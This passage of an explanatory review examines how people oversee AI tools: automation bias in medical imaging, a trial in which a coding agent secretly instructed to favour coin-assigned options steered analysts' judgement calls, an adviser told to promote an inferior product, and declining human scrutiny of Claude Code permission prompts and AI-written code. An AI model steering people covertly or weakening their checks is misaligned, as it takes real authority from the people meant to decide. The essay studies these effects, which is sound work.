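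Suppose a reviewer mentally scores each of a tool's proposals for how suspicious it looks. The scores for right proposals follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores for wrong ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she rejects everything that scores above 1, she catches 84% of the errors and wrongly rejects 16% of the right proposals. If she raises the bar to 2, she can still tell right proposals from wrong ones equally well, but she catches only 50% of the errors and wrongly rejects about 2% of the right proposals.

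Raising the bar can also be the right thing to do. If the tool is wrong with probability e, and an escaped error does R times as much damage as a wrongful override, the bar that minimises the total damage is

s/2 + (1/s) · ln[(1 − e) / (e·R)],

where s is her sensitivity, here 2. With R at 10, the best bar is 0.95 for a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and 2.15 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. Her catch rate falls from 85% to 44%, although she is making the best possible use of what she sees. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has become careless. It is a fault if she raises the bar further than the damage from escaped errors justifies, which is a real danger in cancer screening or airport security.

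Caruso and colleagues suggest that people absorb the rarity of targets through repetition rather than deliberately choosing a strategy. They found larger shifts when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, which in a search for rare targets mostly means being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find. Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, though only one publication had tested them.

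Laboratory studies may exaggerate the prevalence effect on reviewers, because many reviewers don't learn straight away whether they were right. People who sort items into categories without feedback have sometimes done the opposite, widening a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer of an excellent tool might therefore start objecting to trivial faults. The size of the prevalence effect is also uncertain. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

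The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experimental attempts to do so, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also produced more false alarms. This would be expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognizing one.

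### The tool's answer as an anchor

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their judgement towards the first answer they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. A tool's answer is usually relevant, so a reviewer should give it some weight, but she makes a mistake if it still sways her when her own evidence is better.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

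| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are large, but they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Right suggestions presumably helped, so the harm compared with having no suggestion is probably smaller. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. In a more recent study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

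Experience seems to help reviewers notice an AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the pattern may depend heavily on who took part.

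Reviewers are probably also more likely to miss an AI's errors in difficult cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), pathologists who classified liver cancers on their own were right in 76% of the hardest cases and 92% of the easier ones. When an AI gave them a wrong answer, they were right in 31% of the hardest cases and 65% of the easier ones. Some of this drop may not be due to the advice, since cases that fool an AI may be harder for people too.

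A tool can also mislead a reviewer by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that in the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. But when the AI marked something harmless, they correctly dismissed 39% of these cases, up from 21% alone. Both changes would follow if using the AI simply made readers less willing to call anything cancer.

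Marks also change where people look. Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Their accuracy improved overall, but spending less time on unmarked areas is a disadvantage when the cancer is in one of them.

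### Pathologists under time pressure

Reviewers are often in a hurry, which might make them rely on a tool more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts judged the images first without help and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a working AI. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

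The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists also need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the cells in a sample, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right about this when working alone ended up wrong along with the AI. In 29 assessments, the AI's estimate helped an expert correct a mistake, so these changes of mind did slightly more harm than good on the 25% question.

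The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often experts who started with a right answer switched to a wrong one after wrong advice. But some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without an AI, and no group judged the images twice unaided to show how many.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that the experts gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own earlier judgement and 0.44 to the AI's when making their final estimates. Averaging like this is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. But the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

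Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The authors conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That seems too strong, because the difference could easily be chance with only 19 cases per condition and such widely scattered errors.

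Relying more on the AI also may not have been a mistake. The experts' own estimates got worse when they had to hurry, but the AI's did not, so the AI deserved more weight. Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance, and a ten-second countdown is rather different from the pressure to finish a tray of specimens before going home.

### Trust that is slow to fall

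*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether reviewers notice a failing tool. The researchers played 40 recorded heart sounds to 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified each sound as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that they had read was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten.

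Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half followed a *judge-first procedure*, in which they recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. Their first answers also show how well people did without the AI.

In the first block of ten sounds, participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, worse than the AI. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people. By the last block, they were right 58% of the time. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

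Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it when the researchers asked general questions afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In the judge-first group, people lost confidence in their own unaided answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers had not got worse.

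The trial is reasonable evidence that judging first did not protect these participants, and weak evidence that it harmed them. In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but comparing them on the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09.

In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. The mismatch doesn't seem to have made the sounds harder to judge, since unaided accuracy held up, but it may have made people less sure of themselves.

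Deferring to the AI was less foolish than it looks. Participants did not learn the right answer after each sound, so the main sign of trouble was that they and the AI disagreed. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is, by her reckoning,

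(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89%.

She should therefore give way, and each disagreement is a reason to doubt herself.

Disagreements are also poor evidence that the AI has broken down. She would expect to disagree 27% of the time with an AI that is 96% accurate, and 50% of the time with one that guesses at random. If she disagrees with it on five sounds out of ten, the odds that it is guessing rise by a factor of only about 3.3. If she knew the right answers and saw it make five mistakes in ten, the odds would rise by a factor of more than 11,000. So without feedback, even someone who reasons perfectly can be slow to lose trust in the AI.

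That excuse is weaker in the last block, because an AI that is always wrong would disagree with this physician about 75% of the time, which should have been hard to overlook. Some people may also learn poorly from the evidence they do get. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

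### Telling these causes from saved effort

A reviewer who skips checks to save effort is making a choice, so she should check more when missing an error would have worse consequences for her. But a reviewer whose attention has lapsed, or who has looked at the evidence and been swayed by the tool, may fail to do better even if she wants to.

Experiments with rewards suggest that the prevalence effect is partly a matter of choice. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were distributed unequally than when they were distributed equally. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect, but larger rewards might have changed that result.

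It also helps to know whether a reviewer looked at the evidence before accepting a wrong answer. In the eye-tracking experiment with breast-screening readers, detection of the cancers that the AI had overlooked fell by almost half. Yet the readers' eyes settled on the images only slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Such small changes seem unlikely to account for so many missed cancers. But these are averages, and a better test would be whether the readers' eyes ever rested on the cancer itself.

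If the share of errors a reviewer catches falls over several hours of a shift and recovers after a break, while the tool's error rate and her stake in the work stay the same, fading attention is the likely cause. This test isn't conclusive, because checking takes more effort when she is tired, and she might sensibly choose to do less of it.

The judge-first group in the heart-sound trial gives the clearest evidence that reviewers don't defer only to save effort. These participants listened to each sound and gave an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. Keeping that answer would have taken no more work than switching, but in the last three blocks their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. They may have switched because they believed the false 96% figure, or because the AI's answer anchored them whether or not they believed it. An experimenter could separate these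 explanations by telling some participants the right answer after every case. If belief in the figure caused the switching, those participants should soon stop deferring to a failing AI. If they kept switching even after rating the AI as unreliable, anchoring would be the better explanation.

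## How a tool settles questions that have no single right answer

Every recording in the heart-sound trial was either normal or abnormal, so the researchers could tell when a participant had wrongly deferred to the AI. But much professional work involves *judgement calls*, which have more than one defensible answer. For example, an analyst who studies whether an advice service makes farms more productive must choose between measuring crops per hectare and crops per dollar spent. If she takes a tool's suggestion, nobody can mark her choice wrong. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom* that the usual definition of overreliance assumes a correct answer exists.

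When a question has no single right answer, researchers can still measure how much a tool influences analysts by tossing a coin to decide which of two options it favours. If the tool has no influence, analysts will agree with it half the time on average, whatever their own preferences. Suppose 80% of analysts prefer to measure crops per hectare. Then 80% will agree with the tool when it favours that measure and 20% when it favours the other, which averages out at 50%.

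If people choose the tool's option in a share a of decisions, and the coin lands each way equally often, the tool's effect is

2a − 1.

This is how much more often people choose an option when the tool favours it than when the tool favours the alternative. If nobody picks an option merely to defy the tool, this is also the share of decisions that the coin settled.

Researchers can also create a right answer by making some options worse on purpose. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues did this in an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). They asked 233 people about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and gave some of them an AI adviser secretly instructed to promote an inferior option. The instruction raised the odds of preferring that option five- to eightfold, yet most people still called the adviser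 helpful. This design can show that advice did harm, but not who decides when all the options are reasonable.

### The farm-advice trial

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Herdagdelen et al., 2026), people usually assume that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent does the legwork and the expert makes the decisions that matter. The study tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't defined productivity.

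The analysts had to make four decisions to reach an estimate, and then make a recommendation. For each analyst and each decision, a coin toss that the analysts didn't know about determined which of two options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view and make the strongest honest case for it. It was told not to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

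The table combines the options listed in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) with the agreement rates reported in a Chinese account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | Two defensible options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
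| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after enrolment, or by their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so the agent's effect was about 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This means the coin determined about 72% of the decisions. In another 14% the analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, and in the remaining 14% they went against it.

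Analysts often didn't oppose the agent because they had not yet formed a view. In 77% of decisions, the agent named its preferred option before the analyst took a side, according to KIberblick's German account *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But the agent also changed analysts' minds. In 38 cases, an analyst had expressed a preference before the agent did. When the agent argued for the other option, 60% of the analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it in a single line. The sample is small, and some of the preferences may have been weak, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

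The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% who did so when it favoured discontinuing the service. The estimated effect of 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Analysts had less left to decide by that stage, because each earlier choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

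An exploratory analysis supports this explanation. Among analysts who recommended either rollout or discontinuation, the options that the coin had assigned for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is approximate because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. Still, a manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would probably have found that it followed sensibly from the estimate, and would have missed the steps where the agent had most of its influence.

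### Persuaded, or just going along

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendations (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

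The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems. The question was why the analysts had chosen one option over the other, and a good answer gives reasons, whoever thought of them first. People who adopt a colleague's argument don't usually cite the colleague either. Most analysts also correctly remembered which options they had chosen. Herdagdelen and his co-authors leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it.

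Better evidence that experts can overlook an influence on their own judgement comes from another field. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. The analysts in the farm trial mostly left out the tool's influence rather than denying it.

An analyst who thought two measures were about equally good could reasonably have accepted the agent's argument for one of them. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so its arguments showed that its own option was reasonable but not that it was better. If the agent had suggested the other option, most of the analysts would have given equally good reasons for that choice, and the board would have read those reasons as an expert's independent judgement.

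### How far the result carries

In the trial, Claude Code had hidden instructions to argue for one option, which ordinary agents may do less often. Without those instructions, it might have listed both options or kept its preference to itself, leaving the analysts to decide more for themselves. The instructions probably also made it argue harder than usual. The 72 points are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary agent's influence, which could be much smaller.

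The study also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. An agricultural economist would probably have had firmer views on how to measure productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had worked in data analysis for two years or less, although 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun, when some data could already have been available. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the results. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which would be hard to produce by choosing a convenient measure. It would have mattered more if the borderline result on the final recommendation had been significant.

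Another Chinese account of this trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 participants, however, only a large difference between groups would have stood out. Expertise did seem to help in Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), where 20 professionals thought aloud as they did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but they finished less. The two results are compatible, because an expert can recognise an invalid solution but has no error to find when the agent's choice is defensible.

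### The analysts who worked without AI

Eleven more analysts did the farm task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had used AI found serious errors in method or code in six of the 11, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

Chance alone would produce such a large gap in errors less than once in a thousand times. But the researchers randomly assigned only the agent's preferences, and the 11 analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so. They may have differed from the others in skill, habits or motivation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the agent. A fair test would have randomly assigned analysts to work with or without AI.

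The agent may well have prevented many errors, since current agents are good at checking code. If so, it made the analyses more reliable while taking over much of the judgement in them. An organisation that tracked only errors would see the improvement but miss the change in who was deciding. KIberblick makes a similar point about software, that reviewers who look only for faults will approve an agent's choice of library or database design because there is nothing wrong with it.

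### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A manager may have the right to reject any of her subordinate's proposals. But if she knows too little about the alternatives to pick a better one, and the two of them want broadly similar things, she does best to approve whatever he suggests. He then has real authority over those decisions, even though she approves them.

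In their model, the manager learns enough to make her own choice with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. She decides for herself whenever she is informed. The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability

(1 − E)e.

If a manager who signs every decision is informed 30% of the time and her subordinate is informed 90% of the time, he settles the 63% of decisions where he is informed and she is not. As he becomes better informed, his share grows, even if she works just as hard. Athey, Bryan and Gans later adapted this model to AI.

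The analysts in the farm trial had formal authority over every decision, since they could have told the agent to use either option. The 72% is a rough measure of the agent's real authority. In one respect the agent had more real authority than Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. The manager in the model follows her own preference once she is informed, but most of the analysts who had already stated a preference gave way when the agent disagreed. They may have thought the agent knew better, or not cared enough to argue. The model also doesn't explain why a manager who rubber-stamps a proposal would come to regard it as her own.

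A reviewer can check diligently and still lose real authority if the tool has already determined what she checks. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop where people checked that the sources behind an AI's answer existed. The sources were out of date, but nobody checked for that. Similarly, an analyst in the farm trial could have verified every line of code that calculated yield per hectare without asking whether yield per hectare was the right measure.

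This makes it hard to tell from records of real work who is in charge. Anthropic studied about 400,000 coding sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Hamamoto's *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* reports that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Even a split that seems sensible doesn't settle who was in charge, since the analysts in the farm trial formally made every decision. A person may announce a plan that the agent suggested a moment earlier, and carrying out a plan can also involve judgement calls, such as how to weight the farms. Without something like the coin toss, a log records who stated a choice but not what would have happened if the agent had favoured another.

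### Agreement produced by a shared tool

Organisations often ask several people to review an important decision, expecting their idiosyncrasies to cancel out. This works less well if they all consult the same model. Herdagdelen and his co-authors ran their agent repeatedly without assigning it any preferences, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had picked at random, any particular set of five would have come up in about 3% of runs. The ordinary agent therefore has consistent preferences of its own, even if it argues for them less forcefully than the agent in the trial did.

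Suppose five analysts consider a question on which analysts working alone would split evenly between two options. If they decide independently, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If they all use an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree about 47% of the time. The board would then be wrong to treat a unanimous panel as five separate opinions. The 86% comes from an agent instructed to take sides, so the real figure may be lower, but any shared influence makes unanimity less informative. The researchers warn that such false consensus could also make AI safety reviews less independent.

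Scientific peer review offers some evidence from real use. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-written reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. For 60 of the papers, the researchers generated fresh AI reviews and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning and language. The AI reviews averaged 0.88 and the human ones 0.81. The gap was wider when the researchers compared only the listed weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't fully explain it.

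The AI reviewers' scores also correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human reviewers' scores (0.15). If the AI reviewers agreed because they all recognised the same merits, their scores should also have correlated better with the human ones, unless the humans were poor judges. Baumann and colleagues note that human scores were better than AI scores at predicting which papers the conference accepted. This is weak evidence that the humans judged well, since the people who make those decisions read the reviews first and may have discounted the ones that seemed machine-written.

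Other evidence suggests that agents need not narrow the range of methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data as 73 earlier human teams. The human teams' answers had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent did the analysis 20 times without human help. Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a wider one. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones.

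These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks differed. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models in each run, compared with about 16 for a human team, so it could include many options without choosing between them. In the farm trial, the agent had to choose one option each time. An agent may be able to use many methods and still recommend the same one whenever someone asks for a single answer.

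Reviewers may also share a tool's interpretation of the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent mostly did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Reviewers who recalculated the estimates would have found them sound and could all have endorsed a conclusion that came from the instruction.

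## What happens to review over months of use

Most experiments on reliance last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens to a reviewer who uses the same tool every day for half a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Evidence on longer periods comes mainly from the records of companies, courts and hospitals, which cover real work but rarely show which of the tool's proposals were wrong.

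Records also don't separate changes with different causes. A reviewer may tire during a session or grow used to the tool over months, or the tool may improve, in which case checking it less could be sensible. Someone who approves more AI-written code in June than in January may have become careless, or the code may have improved.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code used to require the user's approval for each action by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have instead defaulted to *auto mode*, in which a program called a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with figures on how badly manual review was working. The company was promoting its own product, but it gives enough detail to judge most of the figures.

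Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users clicked without reading. The approval rate alone can't show that, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. The security newsletter *Resilient Cyber* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Refusals may therefore have fallen from 7% to 3% of prompts, but this could be because the agent's proposals improved.

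Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people still review the proposals that matter to them, since a bad plan can waste an afternoon and a routine command rarely does. But a plan is often a judgement call, and a user may reject a competent one because she wants something else.

The approval rate also leaves out every action that users never see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. One broad rule removes hundreds of later checks. These figures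 are better evidence of reduced checking than the 97%, although some of these users may have confined the agent to a machine where it could do little damage.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the classifier let through, so having them review what it missed would have added little protection.

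That gap is too large to dismiss, but 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where deleting a database would have done them no harm, so they had little reason to check. Anthropic also doesn't report a wrongful override rate, meaning how often safe commands were refused, for either the testers or the classifier. The classifier doesn't refuse everything, since at one customer, Gusto, only about 10% of sessions include a refusal.

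The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the fading attention found in laboratory studies of vigilance. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. An experimenter could plant several dangerous commands at random points in each session, though the first might put testers on their guard.

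### Users who have had the agent for longer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

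That may be right, but more interruption needn't mean better monitoring. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving steps, interrupting is her only way to object before the agent finishes. She could therefore interrupt more often even if she paid less attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote.

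People interrupt for many reasons besides catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. If they interrupt for the same mix of reasons as the sample, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction, so we can't tell whether that is enough supervision.

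The comparison may also be between different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. Others may just have taken a while to find the setting that turns approvals off. Following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th would solve the first problem but not the second.

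Long use is also different from expertise. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. One instruction from an expert typically led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Yet among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. Letting an agent do more between checks is less worrying when the user can recover from its mistakes. But the ratings partly depended on whether users corrected Claude, so some of the gap in success may come from how expertise was measured.

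### Reviewers of AI-written code

In open-source software, someone must review each *pull request* (a proposed change to the shared code) before it goes in, and the same reviewers appear repeatedly in the records. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their 11,429 reviews span about seven months of 2025. The researchers compared each person's early reviews with their later ones, so a difference between light and heavy users can't explain the result.

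| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

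Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. That doesn't follow, because a sensible reviewer checks a tool's code less closely when its error rate falls. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers often write them because they have found something wrong, so better code would bring fewer comments and more approvals even from someone who read every line. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), but better code could explain that too.

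In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. An improvement in only one agent would be unlikely to produce such similar rises, but all three received updates during 2025, and the projects may have learned which jobs to give them. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so size doesn't explain the rises, but quality may still have improved.

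The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the date made little difference. If the code had improved, approvals should have risen with the date for new and experienced reviewers alike. But this is not strong evidence of habituation, because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. Comparing new and experienced reviewers on the same pull requests in the same month would be a better test.

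The typical wait between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues sensibly attribute this to longer queues rather than slower reading. Nobody recorded how long reviewers spent looking at the code, which would have measured inspection better than delay or comments.

### When the agent itself gets better

People sometimes intervene less because there is less to correct. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that, among the company's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged whether tasks succeeded, so the doubling is approximate, but a drop in interventions is what one would hope to see if the agent was failing less.

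In the same study, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases. If people gave the agent more freedom only because it had improved, these turns should have lengthened suddenly with each new model. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed. However, people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also make the growth smoother. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the trend concerns a small minority of uses.

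By changing a setting, a company can change review habits much faster than experience does. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. People can also forget their old habits. In a conversation on Simon Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team recalled that people using Claude Opus 4 still read permission prompts, but could no longer remember pressing "yes".

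### Courts and child protection

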